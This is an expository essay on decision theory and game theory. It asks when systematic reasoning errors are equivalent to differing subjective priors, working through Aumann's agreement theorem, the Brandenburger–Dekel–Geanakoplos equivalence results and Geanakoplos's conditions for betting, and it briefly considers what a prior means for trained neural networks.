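# Reasoning errors as subjective priors: when the two are equivalent, and whether this holds for trained neural networks

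## Priors, updating and reasoning errors

Bayesian decision theory is the standard formal account of how to form beliefs and act on them. An agent assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, revises them as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the best expected result. People, firms and trained neural networks often act in ways that their evidence does not support. The theory allows two explanations, that the agent reasoned badly or that it reasoned correctly from unusual prior beliefs. It can be hard to tell which is right from the evidence and the action alone, and economists have argued for decades about whether the two explanations always differ.

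Suppose one person in ten has a certain condition, and a test for it is right 80% of the time, both for people who have the condition and for people who don't. Of 1,000 people tested, 100 have the condition, and 80 of them test positive. So do 180 of the 900 who don't have it. Someone who tests positive therefore has the condition with probability 80/260, or about 0.31. An agent who ignores the condition's base rate (how common it is) and considers only the test's accuracy would say 0.8, and so would an agent who started out thinking the condition as likely as not and updated correctly.

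### Bayes' rule and expected utility

A *state* is a full description of everything that matters to a problem, so that anyone who knew the true state would have no question left. The medical example needs only four: the person has the condition or doesn't, and the result is positive or negative. The agent's *prior* gives probabilities before the evidence arrives. The *likelihood* of some evidence under a hypothesis is the probability of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis is true: here 0.8 for a positive result in someone with the condition, and 0.2 in someone without it. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis H given the evidence E:

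P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

For the positive test this is 0.8 × 0.1 divided by (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 0.08/0.26, which is 0.31 again.

The rule has a second form that uses odds, meaning the probability of the hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A positive result multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, P(E | H) / P(E | not H), which is 0.8/0.2 = 4. Prior odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, and prior odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. An agent who ignores the base rate leaves the prior odds out of the product, which is equivalent to setting them to one, and so reaches the same probability as an agent with a prior of 0.5.

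An agent's beliefs affect which action it chooses. The expected utility of an action is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the value of the action's outcome in that state. If a needless treatment and a missed case are equally bad, treatment has the higher expected utility whenever the probability of the condition is above one half. An agent that assigns the condition a probability of 0.31 therefore sends the patient home, while an agent that assigns it 0.8 treats her.

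One can't infer the agent's belief from the treatment alone. An agent that assigns a probability of 0.31 will also treat if it counts a missed case as more than 2.25 times as bad as a needless treatment. Robin Hanson discusses the general version of this problem in *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. Expected utility is a sum of products of probability and utility, so one can rescale the two together without changing any decision. Hanson doesn't conclude that probability and utility are the same thing, since calling an event unlikely means something different from calling its outcome unimportant.

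Economists who talk about Bayesian rationality usually have in mind the axioms of the statistician Leonard Savage, who worked from preferences back to beliefs. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences obey the axioms, the agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, and the preferences fix the probabilities and utilities together (Hédoin 2016, *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*). He also understood preferences in terms of choices. Anyone who takes this view strictly will count as a prior whatever probability function fits the choices, largely regardless of what went on inside the agent. The internal process matters much more to people who think of a belief as something an agent actually has.

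### Two things called a prior

The word "prior" covers two different objects, and a good part of the dispute about errors turns on which one a writer means. A *prior over hypotheses* gives probabilities to the possible answers before the agent sees the evidence. In the example it is 0.1 for the condition and 0.9 against. A *joint prior* gives probabilities to hypotheses and evidence together, so it includes the agent's view of how the evidence comes about. The correct joint prior for the medical test looks like this:

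| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the condition | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Does not have it | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

The last column is the prior over hypotheses. The rest of the table also holds the likelihoods. Applying Bayes' rule means crossing out the column for the outcome that didn't happen and rescaling what is left.

If everyone agrees on how accurate the test is, and "prior" means the prior over hypotheses, then only a prior of 0.5 takes a correct reasoner from a positive result to 0.8. With a joint prior, there are many more ways to reach 0.8. For example, an agent could accept that one person in ten has the condition, but believe that the test catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags only 2.5% of everyone else. This agent is wrong only about the test. Because joint priors can account for so many more errors, it is much easier to show that an error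 is equivalent to one, and doing so tells you less about the error.

The joint sense is also more general. Tyrrell_McAllister (2011), in *[SEQ RERUN] Priors as Mathematical Objects*, relays a definition of a prior as a probability distribution over whole sequences of observations, in effect a giant look-up table that already contains everything the agent would conclude from any sequence of evidence.

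Statisticians disagree about whether either object is a belief. In *What is a prior distribution*, Andrew Gelman (2012) imagines someone stepping on a scale that is accurate to about 0.1 kg and analysing the reading with a prior for their own weight that has a standard deviation of 10,000 kg. Nobody believes that about their weight, but the analysis still works. Gelman prefers to call the joint distribution a model that reflects assumptions, which are sometimes somebody's beliefs and sometimes not. Subjective Bayesians hold a view closer to the opposite. *Testing for Priors* describes one version, in which your prior is the mathematical representation of whatever beliefs you have, though it also says that priors are difficult to determine in real cases.

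### Errors, random and systematic

*Bounded rationality* means reasoning under limits of time, memory and computation. The medical example has only two hypotheses and one test result, so it can be solved by hand. A problem with thirty yes-or-no facts has over a billion states, and nobody can hold a joint prior over all of them. Agents with limits take shortcuts, such as forgetting things, considering only a few possibilities, or answering an easier question than the one they face ("how accurate is this test?").

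An *information processing error* is a failure to draw from one's information everything that it implies, and it can happen without any mistake in arithmetic. Brandenburger, Dekel and Geanakoplos (1992), in *Correlated Equilibrium with Generalized Information Structures*, give the example of reading a newspaper. People take the article at face value, and hardly anyone considers how it would have read if the facts had been different, though doing so might well tell them more about what happened.

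Some errors are noise. A tired doctor who knows the right method but makes occasional slips may get 0.31 on Monday, 0.25 on Tuesday and 0.4 on Wednesday from the same evidence. If the slips don't favor one direction, they tend to cancel out over many patients. A doctor who ignores the base rate gets 0.8 every time. Only a systematic error like this looks like a prior, since a fixed prior and fixed evidence always give the same posterior. Explaining the tired doctor's answers as correct reasoning would require a different prior each day.

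### Common priors and Aumann's theorem

Suppose two doctors see the same positive result, and one gives a probability of 0.31 while the other gives 0.8. Most economic theory excludes this case through the *common prior assumption*, under which agents' beliefs differ only because their information differs. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) formalizes the assumption using a finite set of states. Each player has a prior over the states and a *partition*, which divides them into non-overlapping cells, and learns which cell contains the true state. The assumption is that all players have the same prior. For Aumann, information could include experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup, which makes it hard to think of a disagreement that would refute the assumption.

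The best-known consequence is an older result from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. *Common knowledge* is a strong condition: both people must know the posteriors, each must know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the first person's posterior for an event is q1 and the second's is q2. Then there is a set of states P that contains the true state and is a union of cells from each person's partition. The first person's posterior must be q1 in every one of their cells inside P, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The probability of the event given P is a weighted average of these posteriors, so it is also q1. The same argument with the second person's cells shows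 that this probability is q2. Both calculations use the same prior and the same set, so q1 = q2.

Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, on which both people have a uniform prior. Each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has seen, each learns less from the other's number, but the theorem implies that they will eventually agree if they keep exchanging numbers and revising their own.

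Two people with a common prior can know each other's posteriors and still disagree. In a four-state example from the same paper, one person's posterior is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3, and each knows the other's number, but the second can't be sure that the first knows the second's. The set-up also assumes that both people update correctly. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, points out that the usual motivation for assuming a common prior supports only the claim that rational agents update on one, not the stronger claim that they have common knowledge of what it is.

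People often disagree with others whose opinions they respect. In 1976, Aumann granted that one might take this as evidence against common priors, but he did not think it conclusive, because people who respect each other's acumen may still suspect each other of errors in calculating posteriors. He meant systematic biases of the sort that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman had described two years earlier, not simple arithmetical mistakes. He thus already recognized different priors and bad reasoning as two possible explanations for the same disagreements.

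### Why economists did not just let priors differ

We could simply say that the two doctors have different priors. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists were so unwilling to give this kind of explanation. Savage's theory derives a separate utility function and set of probabilities for each person. Economists readily accepted the personal utilities but resisted the personal probabilities.

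Hédoin reports that some economists resisted letting priors differ between agents partly because they feared that "anything goes". If you can choose each agent's prior freely, you can explain any economic event. The same worry applies to reasoning errors. If one mistake calls for a prior of 0.5 and the next, by the same agent about the same condition, calls for a prior of 0.02, then "prior" is just a label for whatever the agent did. Some economists thought it better to model apparent differences in priors as information processing errors, or to put them into the utility function. Hédoin finds none of this convincing, since utilities that vary from person to person are no less ad hoc than probabilities that do. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also rejects the idea that anything can happen once priors differ, and examines what still follows when they do.

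A more common defence is that shared experience removes disagreement. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) describes this as the usual justification, then examines it in a model. Experience can remove a difference in priors over hypotheses while leaving a difference in joint priors, as the medical example shows. If the doctors with priors of 0.1 and 0.5 see five positive results in a row, from tests that err independently, they reach 0.991 and 0.999. They now agree for practical purposes, but only because they share the likelihoods. A doctor who thought the test was no better than a coin toss would keep the same prior after any number of results.

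Hanson argues that a prior's origin can discredit it. If you learned that someone had put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and randomly changed your prior, you would probably want to change it back. Someone who knowingly keeps a prior unlike everyone else's must therefore believe that a special process linked their prior to the facts and that no such process operated in other people. That is hard to reconcile with how genes and culture ordinarily work.

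The common prior assumption, though, describes real people badly. It implies that traders who differ only in their information should refuse to trade with each other, because the other side's eagerness to sell is a reason not to buy. But as Hédoin notes, people do trade in financial markets.

### Agents whose prior nobody wrote down

A *learned agent* is a system whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Usually it is a neural network, a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure gradually changes the weights until the function's outputs score well on examples or tasks. Economists have somewhat similar models. In *Games of Incomplete Information Played by Statisticians* (Liang, 2018), players see the same data and disagree because they learn from it in different ways. The common prior assumption is the special case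 in which there is only one way to learn.

A textbook problem states the agent's prior at the start ("one person in ten has a certain condition"), and the rest is calculation. For a learned agent, nobody writes a probability for the condition into the weights or the training code. A language model does compute a probability for each possible next piece of text, and together these probabilities amount to something like the giant look-up table over sequences. But the probability that a text continues with "she is ill" is not the probability that she is ill. Attributing a prior about the patient to such a system therefore requires inferring it from the system's behaviour or internal workings, and deciding whether to infer a prior over hypotheses or a joint one.

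Faruk Gul's *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* raises a version of this problem in game theory. It objects that, on one reading, Aumann's model describes only the players' current beliefs, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. On that reading, the earlier stage at which players supposedly held a prior has no meaning, and the prior is just a notational device for writing down their posteriors. One could similarly argue that a learned agent's responses to evidence can be measured, but its prior is something the theorist adds afterwards.

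There are three main positions on how errors and priors relate. Some hold that the two are interchangeable. Brandenburger and colleagues proved a version of this for games, where replacing processing errors with differing priors leaves the players' choices and expected payoffs unchanged. Others hold that the replacement works only if the agent's responses meet certain testable conditions. For instance, when asked for a probability before the medical test, the Bayesian with the unusual prior says 0.5, while an agent who knows the base rate but fails to use it says 0.1. Still others hold that errors and beliefs are different in kind even when they produce identical behaviour. An agent who neglected the base rate may well correct its answer to 0.31 when reminded of it, whereas the agent who began at 0.5 has no reasoning error to correct.

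## The theorem that processing errors and differing priors are interchangeable in games

The strongest argument for treating errors and priors as interchangeable comes from two results in game theory that Brandenburger and colleagues circulated as a working paper in 1988 and published in 1992. One result replaces errors with differing priors, and the other turns correct reasoners with different priors into players who share a prior but make errors. Both proofs are short, and their details determine what stays the same when one description replaces the other.

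### Information sets that overlap

A *possibility correspondence* P maps each state s to the set P(s) of states the agent considers possible when s is the true state. Unlike the cells of a partition, these *information sets* may partly overlap, and P(s) may exclude s.

*Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) gives an example with two states. In state a the ozone layer is decaying, and in state b it isn't. Decay would produce gamma rays, which scientists would notice and trace to their source. In state b there are no gamma rays, but the scientists don't notice their absence because they didn't think to look for them. So if P gives the states they consider possible, P(a) = {a} but P(b) = {a, b}. Scientists whose information formed a partition would infer in state b, from the absence of rays, that the layer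 is intact. The same two sets describe a gambler who can't accept the news that his horse is losing.

Errors differ in how much of the structure of a partition they destroy. Four properties turn out to matter:

- *Nondelusion*: the true state is always in P(s). The agent never rules out the truth.
- *Knowing that you know*: if the agent at s considers s' possible, then P(s') lies inside P(s). Whatever the agent knows at s, it would also know at any state it considers possible.
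- *Balancedness*: call an event self-evident if the agent knows it has happened whenever it happens. For every self-evident event, we can attach a number to each information set inside the event so that, for every state in the event, the numbers on the sets containing that state add up to 1. Some of the numbers may be negative.
- *Positive balancedness*: we can do the same without negative numbers.

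A partition has all four properties, with the number 1 on every cell. The ozone example also has all four, where we can put 1 on {a, b} and 0 on {a} to cover the event {a, b}. The scientists do make an error, but it is mild by these standards.

### Correlated equilibrium

In the games that Brandenburger and colleagues study, each player has a finite set of actions, and the payoffs depend only on the players' actions. A *correlated equilibrium* adds signals to the game: a set of states, a prior and a partition of the states for each player, and a rule that assigns each player an action in each cell of their partition. At every state, each player's action must have the highest expected payoff given that player's information. For example, a traffic light provides signals to two drivers at a crossroads. Its color doesn't change the payoffs from a collision, and it matters to each driver only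 as a clue to what the other will do.

The equilibrium is *objective* if all players have the same prior and *subjective* if their priors may differ. A *generalized* correlated equilibrium is defined the same way, except that possibility correspondences replace the partitions.

Players in a generalized equilibrium don't know that they make errors. If they understood their own possibility correspondence, they could work out which states would have produced the signal they received, and their information would again form a partition. They do know what every other player does in each state, so they can be wrong about each other's actions only by being wrong about the state. The authors find these assumptions no stranger than the usual model of a single agent who misreads evidence but knows what would follow from each possible state. They also consider a reading in which all players know about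 everyone's errors but can't do anything about them, and don't find it compelling.

### Matching Pennies

In Matching Pennies, player 1 chooses U or D and player 2 chooses L or R. Player 1 wins one unit from player 2 if the result is (U, L) or (D, R), and loses one unit otherwise. If the players share a prior and make no errors, neither can expect to gain in any correlated equilibrium. A player who tosses a coin to choose an action gets zero on average whatever the other does, so the best action is never worth less than zero. Since the game is zero-sum, the two players' average expectations add up to zero, so every expectation is zero.

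Brandenburger and colleagues construct an equilibrium with errors in which the players do expect to gain. It has six states and a common prior:

| State | Prior | Player 1 considers possible | Player 1 plays | Player 2 considers possible | Player 2 plays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | {1} | U | {1, 4, 5} | L |
| 2 | 3/20 | {1, 2} | U | {2, 3, 6} | R |
| 3 | 3/20 | {1, 3} | U | {2, 3, 6} | R |
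| 4 | 3/20 | {4, 6} | D | {1, 4, 5} | L |
| 5 | 3/20 | {5, 6} | D | {1, 4, 5} | L |
| 6 | 1/5 | {6} | D | {2, 3, 6} | R |

Player 2 has a partition and makes no errors. On learning {1, 4, 5}, player 2 gives state 1 a probability of (1/5)/(1/5 + 3/20 + 3/20) = 2/5. Playing L loses in state 1 and wins in states 4 and 5, so player 2 expects a payoff of 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5. The calculation for {2, 3, 6} is the same.

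Player 1 wins only in states 1 and 6, and in those states knows this and expects a payoff of 1. In state 2, player 1 assigns probabilities 4/7 and 3/7 to states 1 and 2, and so expects 4/7 − 3/7 = 1/7 from playing U. States 3, 4 and 5 work the same way. In effect, player 1 ignores bad news. In state 2, player 1 could have inferred from the absence of the signal {1} that the state was not 1, and therefore that player 2 must be playing R.

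Both players therefore expect to win at every state of a zero-sum game. Player 2 is right, since Player 1 wins with probability 2/5 and loses with probability 3/5, for an average loss of 1/5 of a unit per game.

Errors can also leave everyone better off. In a three-player game from the same paper, all three get 3 if players 1 and 2 choose U and R, whatever player 3 does. If player 1 switched to D, they would get 8 if player 3 chose B but nothing if player 3 chose A. The reverse is true for player 2, who would get 8 by switching to L if player 3 chose A but nothing if player 3 chose B. So player 1 sticks to U only if they think the probability of B is at most 3/8, and player 2 sticks to R only if they think the probability of A is at most 3/8. Without errors and with a common prior, players 1 and 2 always choose D and L, and everyone gets 1.

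Now suppose there are four equally likely states, and player 3 chooses A in states 1 and 2 and B in states 3 and 4. If player 1 in state 3 or 4 fails to rule out states 1 and 2, player 1 gives B a probability of 1/3 and sticks to U. If player 2 makes the mirror-image error, player 2 sticks to R, and all three players actually receive 3.

### From errors to differing priors

The theorem calls two equilibria of a game *decision-theoretically equivalent* if we can match each player's information sets in one equilibrium, one to one, with that player's information sets in the other, so that at matched sets the player takes the same action and expects the same payoff from every available action, including those not taken. These are the payoffs players calculate, not the payoffs they actually receive.

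Proposition 4.1 states that every generalized correlated equilibrium is equivalent in this sense to a subjective correlated equilibrium, in which the players have partitions but their priors may differ. The proof constructs the subjective equilibrium from the generalized one.

1. Take as the new states all possible lists (R₁, ..., Rₙ), where Rᵢ is one of player i's information sets in the original equilibrium.
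2. Let player i learn Rᵢ and nothing else. This gives a partition, since each list has exactly one entry for player i.
3. Let player i take the action that went with Rᵢ in the original equilibrium.
4. Choose player i's new prior so that, after learning Rᵢ, player i gives each combination of the other players' information sets the probability it had under the old prior, given Rᵢ:

new probability of R₋ᵢ given Rᵢ = old probability, given Rᵢ, of the states where the others' information sets are R₋ᵢ

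Here R₋ᵢ is the list with player i's entry removed. We still have to check the payoffs. In the original equilibrium, player i's expected payoff from an action a is the sum, over the states in Rᵢ, of each state's probability times the payoff from a against the others' actions in that state. The others' actions depend only on their information sets, so we can group the states in which the others have the same sets and add up the probabilities within each group. This gives the expected payoff from a in the new equilibrium. Since this is true for every a, the action that was best before is still best.

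For Matching Pennies, the construction gives twelve new states, since player 1 has six information sets and player 2 has two. The players' conditional probabilities are as follows:

| Player 1's set | Player 1's probability of {1, 4, 5} | Player 1's probability of {2, 3, 6} | Player 2's probability of this row, given {1, 4, 5} | Player 2's probability of this row, given {2, 3, 6} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
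| {1} | 1 | 0 | 2/5 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 4/7 | 3/7 | 0 | 3/10 |
| {1, 3} | 4/7 | 3/7 | 0 | 3/10 |
| {4, 6} | 3/7 | 4/7 | 3/10 | 0 |
| {5, 6} | 3/7 | 4/7 | 3/10 | 0 |
| {6} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2/5 |

No common prior could produce these numbers. The combination of {1, 2} for player 1 and {1, 4, 5} for player 2 never occurs in the original equilibrium, and player 2 gives it probability zero, so a common prior would too. But player 1 gives it 4/7 after learning {1, 2}, which is consistent with a common prior only if {1, 2} itself has probability zero. Since player 2 gives {1, 2} probability 3/10 after learning {2, 3, 6}, {2, 3, 6} must also have probability zero. The same argument, starting from {4, 6} and {2, 3, 6}, gives {1, 4, 5} probability zero, which leaves nothing with positive probability.

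So the rewritten player 1 reasons correctly instead of ignoring bad news, but believes that certain pairs of signals occur together when they never do. In the terms of the medical example, the replacement is a joint prior that is wrong about how the evidence is generated.

Geanakoplos likewise concludes that we can treat a single agent whose payoff depends directly on the state as a conventional maximizer with the wrong prior. If decay has a probability of 1/2 in the ozone example, the scientists act like correct reasoners who consider three cases equally likely: decay with gamma rays, decay without them, and an intact layer without them. The second case never happens. The replacement prior also raises the probability of decay from 1/2 to 2/3. We could give gamma rays a different positive probability, but the probability of decay would still be above 1/2.

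Geanakoplos's version also covers games, so this direction of the equivalence holds whether or not states affect payoffs. He still prefers to describe the agents as making errors, because that explains where their mistaken priors came from.

Step 4 fixes only what player i believes after each signal, which limits how much we can read into the new prior. The equivalence holds whatever probabilities we give to the signals themselves, as long as they are positive and add up to one. The new prior is thus a set of posteriors with arbitrary weights, which is close to Gul's complaint that a player's prior may be only a notational device.

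Second, the construction never uses the payoffs, so one new prior serves for every game the players might play with these signals. This partly answers the worry that "anything goes", since we don't have to choose a new prior to explain each action. But it works only if the errors stay the same from game to game. A player who ignores unpleasant news may ignore different news when the payoffs change. In the Matching Pennies example, state 2 is bad news for player 1 because player 2 chooses R. Geanakoplos notes that his model leaves out errors that depend on what other players plan to do. If an agent's errors vary in this way, the replacement prior has to vary with them.

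### From differing priors to errors

Conversely, every subjective correlated equilibrium is equivalent to a generalized one in which the players share a prior (Proposition 4.2). The proof makes one copy of the state space for each player, so that a new state is a pair (s, j), where s is an old state and j identifies the copy. With n players, the common prior probability of (s, j) is player j's old probability for s, divided by n. Whatever the true state (s, j), player i considers possible only the states in copy i that correspond to the cell i would originally have learned at s. Player i's conditional probabilities are unchanged, because the probabilities in copy i are proportional to player i's old prior. Player i's actions and expected payoffs are also unchanged.

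The two doctors have priors of 0.1 and 0.5 for the condition and agree on how accurate the test is. Under the common prior, a fair coin decides which copy they are in. The condition has a probability of 0.1 in the first copy and 0.5 in the second, so its overall probability is 0.3. But the first doctor is always certain of being in the first copy, and the second doctor of being in the second. After a positive result, they therefore give the condition probabilities of 0.31 and 0.8, just as they did when their priors differed.

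These players satisfy "knowing that you know" but not nondelusion, because at every state all the players except one have ruled out the truth. This seems unlike the everyday errors that motivate the theory. People who forget things or miss the significance of an absent signal still consider the truth possible, whereas the doctors are certain, and sometimes wrong, about a coin toss whose only purpose is to pick out a prior.

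A better proof can't avoid this. Matching Pennies has a subjective equilibrium in which each player is always certain of winning and so expects 1. That is impossible with a common prior and nondelusion, because one player loses in any state that occurs, and if that player considers the state possible and gives it positive probability, they must expect less than 1. So every ordinary error is equivalent to some difference in priors, but the converse is false.

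### Miscalculation, rationalizability and the case for subjective priors

A doctor who ignores the base rate has a valid partition, since the doctor learns whether the test was positive or negative, but then miscalculates the probabilities. Remark 4.1 in Brandenburger and colleagues' paper extends the result to mistakes of this kind. Suppose each player has a rule that gives them a set of probabilities in each state, however they arrived at it. The proof of Proposition 4.1 still works, because it starts from what the players believe after their signals and doesn't require that they used Bayes' rule. Any equilibrium produced by errors in calculating conditional probabilities can therefore also be produced by differing priors.

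The players must still choose the best action given what they believe. An action is *rationalizable* if it is a best response to some belief about the other players, who are themselves choosing best responses to some beliefs, and so on. Brandenburger and Dekel showed in 1987 that, in two-player games, the payoffs players can expect in subjective correlated equilibria are exactly the rationalizable ones. (With more players, the beliefs may treat the others' actions as correlated.) By Proposition 4.1, the same limit applies to players who make processing errors. In a prisoner's dilemma, where defecting pays more whatever the other player does, no error about information can lead a player to cooperate. If someone cooperates, we need a different explanation, such as a slip in choosing the action or a payoff we got wrong.

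Brandenburger and colleagues use the two propositions together to justify subjective priors by bounded rationality. When they wrote, only a small minority of economic papers let priors differ, even though doing so easily explains why people bet and trade securities based on different information. The Matching Pennies equilibrium is an example of such betting. Economists who dislike arbitrary priors can think of them as the result of a common prior and imperfect reasoning.

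The justification is good for priors that come from plausible errors, but weaker for assuming differing priors in general. By Proposition 4.2, some error would produce whatever difference in priors an economist wants to assume, but that error may be as odd as the doctors' certainty about the coin. To show that bounded rationality explains the difference, the economist would need to identify the error and show that people make it.

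### What an outside observer can see

Decision-theoretic equivalence concerns the game as the players see it and does not determine how often each pair of actions occurs. In the original Matching Pennies equilibrium, (U, L) has probability 1/5. If we give all of player 1's signals equal weight in the rewritten version, player 1's prior assigns (U, L) probability 5/14. Somebody who kept a record of the games would find that player 1's prior is wrong.

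Brandenburger and colleagues therefore also ask which frequencies of actions an outside observer could see if the players share a prior and that prior gives the objective probability of each state. In Matching Pennies without errors, each of the four pairs of actions must occur a quarter of the time. More generally, if the players make no errors, each action a player takes must be a best response to how often the others take each of their actions when the player takes it.

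Proposition 5.1 gives the corresponding condition for players who make errors but satisfy nondelusion and balancedness, and who know what action they are taking. The frequencies are possible exactly when, for each action a player takes, the others' actual behavior given that action is a weighted sum of beliefs that would make the action a best response. Each belief can give positive probability only to things the others sometimes do when the player takes that action. The weights must add up to one, but they can be negative.

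Allowing negative weights makes any frequencies of play possible in Matching Pennies, provided that each of the four pairs of actions sometimes occurs. U is a best response if player 2 is certain to play L, and also if player 2 is equally likely to play L or R. In the six-state example, player 2 plays L in 2/5 of the cases in which player 1 plays U, and U is not a best response to that frequency. But 2/5 = 6/5 × 1/2 − 1/5 × 1, so it is a weighted average of the two beliefs, with weights of 6/5 and −1/5. Other weights give other frequencies. Each pair must sometimes occur because if (U, L) never did, for example, a player 1 who never rules out the truth and considers only what can happen would have no reason to play U.

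By Proposition 5.2, if the players satisfy nondelusion and positive balancedness, and know their own actions, then players without errors could have produced the same frequencies. This follows from a version of the sure-thing principle, according to which an action that is best whichever of two exclusive cases holds is also best for someone who doesn't know which holds. If an action is best on each of several information sets, then on each set its advantage over any alternative, weighted by the prior and summed over the states, is at least zero. If these sets can be combined with non-negative weights to cover a larger event evenly, the action's total advantage on the larger event is also at least zero. A player who knew only that the event had happened would therefore choose the same action.

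Player 1 in Matching Pennies plays U on the information sets {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Adding {1, 2} and {1, 3} counts state 1 twice, so we subtract {1} to count each of the three states once. U's expected payoff, weighted by the prior, is 4/20 on {1} and 1/20 on each of the other two sets, so the total for the event is 1/20 + 1/20 − 4/20 = −1/10. U therefore has a positive expected payoff at every signal where player 1 chooses it, but loses money overall. An observer who sees these losses can tell that something is wrong with player 1's beliefs, but can't tell from the record of play whether player 1 processes signals badly or has a mistaken joint prior about them.

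### Which errors lead to betting

Geanakoplos worked out how much error it takes before people with a common prior will bet against each other. His result also uses a property called nesting. A possibility correspondence is *nested* if any two of its information sets either don't overlap or lie one inside the other. He interprets this as a fact about memory. An agent's information sets are nested if the agent remembers facts from a list in a fixed order, always starting from the top but sometimes getting further than at other times. They needn't be nested if the agent hears two reports and forgets whichever is bad, since the agent then sometimes remembers only the first and sometimes only the second.

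His main results give a condition for each of three things that correct reasoners with a common prior never do:

| If every agent's errors satisfy | then the agents never |
|---|---|
| Nondelusion, knowing that you know, and nestedness | bet against each other in equilibrium |
| Nondelusion and positive balancedness | bet while it is common knowledge what everyone is doing |
| Nondelusion and balancedness | agree to disagree, in Aumann's sense |

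Each condition is weaker than the one above it, and even the strongest is weaker than having a partition. Each is also necessary: if one agent violates it, there is some situation in which that agent will bet or disagree with people who make no errors at all. (Geanakoplos's general definition of balancedness omits the requirement that the weighted sets lie inside the event. His proof of the result on disagreement uses that requirement, so the table assumes it.)

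Some people who ignore bad news are not easy to exploit. Suppose a gambler learns when his horse is winning but not when it is losing, and the two are equally likely. If he would win 1 or lose 2, he bets only when he knows his horse is winning, so nobody will take the other side. If he would win 1 or lose 1/2, he bets every time, but he gains on average, so again nobody will bet against him. No choice of stakes produces a bet in equilibrium, because his errors satisfy all the conditions in the first row.

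Other agents do lose money. In one of Geanakoplos's examples, states a, b and c have probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. A bet pays the agent 1 in state b and costs 1 otherwise. The agent recognizes state b, but in state a considers a and b possible, and in state c considers b and c possible. The sets {a, b} and {b, c} aren't nested, because they overlap without either containing the other. At either set, the agent gives b a probability of 3/5 and expects to gain 1/5. The agent therefore always bets, and loses 1/7 on average to an opponent who has no information about the state. An agent with no information would have refused the bet and avoided this loss.

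Another example violates the condition that an agent who knows something also knows that it knows it. Three states, a, b and c, are equally likely, and the bet pays −2, −2 and 3 in them respectively. In states a and c the agent considers all three states possible, expects −1/3, and declines. In state b it considers only b and c possible, expects 1/2, and accepts. The agent therefore bets only when it is certain to lose, without realizing it. The opponent offers the bet every time, knowing that the agent will accept only in state b. The opponent can profit this way only because the agent's acceptance isn't common knowledge. The agent's information sets are nested and therefore positively balanced, so if the agent knew that it accepts only in state b, the bet would not take place.

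As Geanakoplos says, all of these results could be stated in terms of priors. But nestedness and knowing that you know have a fairly natural meaning for an agent with a faulty memory, and they would be much harder to recognize in a table of joint probabilities. So even where the two descriptions are formally equivalent, describing the errors can make it easier to predict who will lose money to whom.

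### When the mediator makes the errors

A traffic light only sends signals, but in a *communication equilibrium*, the players first report private information to a mediator, which then sends each of them a message. *Communication Equilibria and Bounded Rationality* (Vellodi, 2010) extends the equivalence to this setting, but assumes that the mediator makes the errors. For example, a traffic light might misread the speeds that approaching drivers report, or a market mechanism might set prices by imperfectly interpreting what people own and want.

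Vellodi's mediators work out each player's message separately. One kind has a prior over the reports it might receive, updates on what it can make out of the actual reports, and then draws a message for each player. Vellodi proves that mediators with overlapping information sets are equivalent to mediators that have partitions but use a different prior for each player's message. The proofs adapt the two constructions from the 1992 paper, and going from different priors to errors again requires a violation of nondelusion. In a version of Matching Pennies with private information, a mediator that Vellodi describes as betting against itself uses two slightly different sets of probabilities, which lets both players expect a small gain. An ordinary mediator would give them zero at best.

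He draws two opposite lessons from the original theorem, and the equivalence alone is no reason to prefer either. One is that the theorem is an implicit defence of the common prior assumption, because letting priors differ amounts to letting people reason badly. The other is that anyone who takes bounded rationality seriously has to take subjective priors just as seriously.

Vellodi also grants that the construction behind Proposition 4.1 may look like cheating. If we enlarge the set of states to include what each agent perceives, every agent has a partition, because the states can be grouped by what that agent perceives. He reads this as an implicit argument that overlapping information sets don't really exist. One could equally conclude that whether an agent has a partition depends on how the theorist describes the states. The scientists who overlook the absence of gamma rays make a processing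 error if the states are "decaying" and "intact". If the states also record what they noticed, the scientists process their information perfectly but are wrong about how often decay goes unnoticed.

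## When one agent's updating errors can be rewritten as mistaken beliefs

The theorem for games matches what players believe after each signal and doesn't constrain the rest of their priors. With a single agent, an observer may also know the agent's probabilities before it saw the evidence, how it would have responded to different evidence, and what evidence it expected. Each of these facts narrows the choice of replacement prior. An observer who knows only what the agent did can explain almost any error as a mistaken belief, but often can't when the explanation must also fit the other facts.

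### The complete class theorem

The oldest result of this kind comes from the statistician Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s studied *decision rules*, which assign an action to every result an experiment might produce. A rule's *risk* in a state is its average loss when that state is the true one. A rule is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. By the *complete class theorem*, if there are finitely many states, every admissible rule is optimal for a Bayesian with some prior over them.

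In *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions*, Wald (1947) showed that, under weak conditions, for any rule that is not optimal for any prior, there is a rule that is optimal for some prior and whose risk is no greater in any state. In *A Complete Class Theorem for Statistical Problems with Finite Sample Spaces*, Brown (1981) proved a version for problems with finitely many possible observations.

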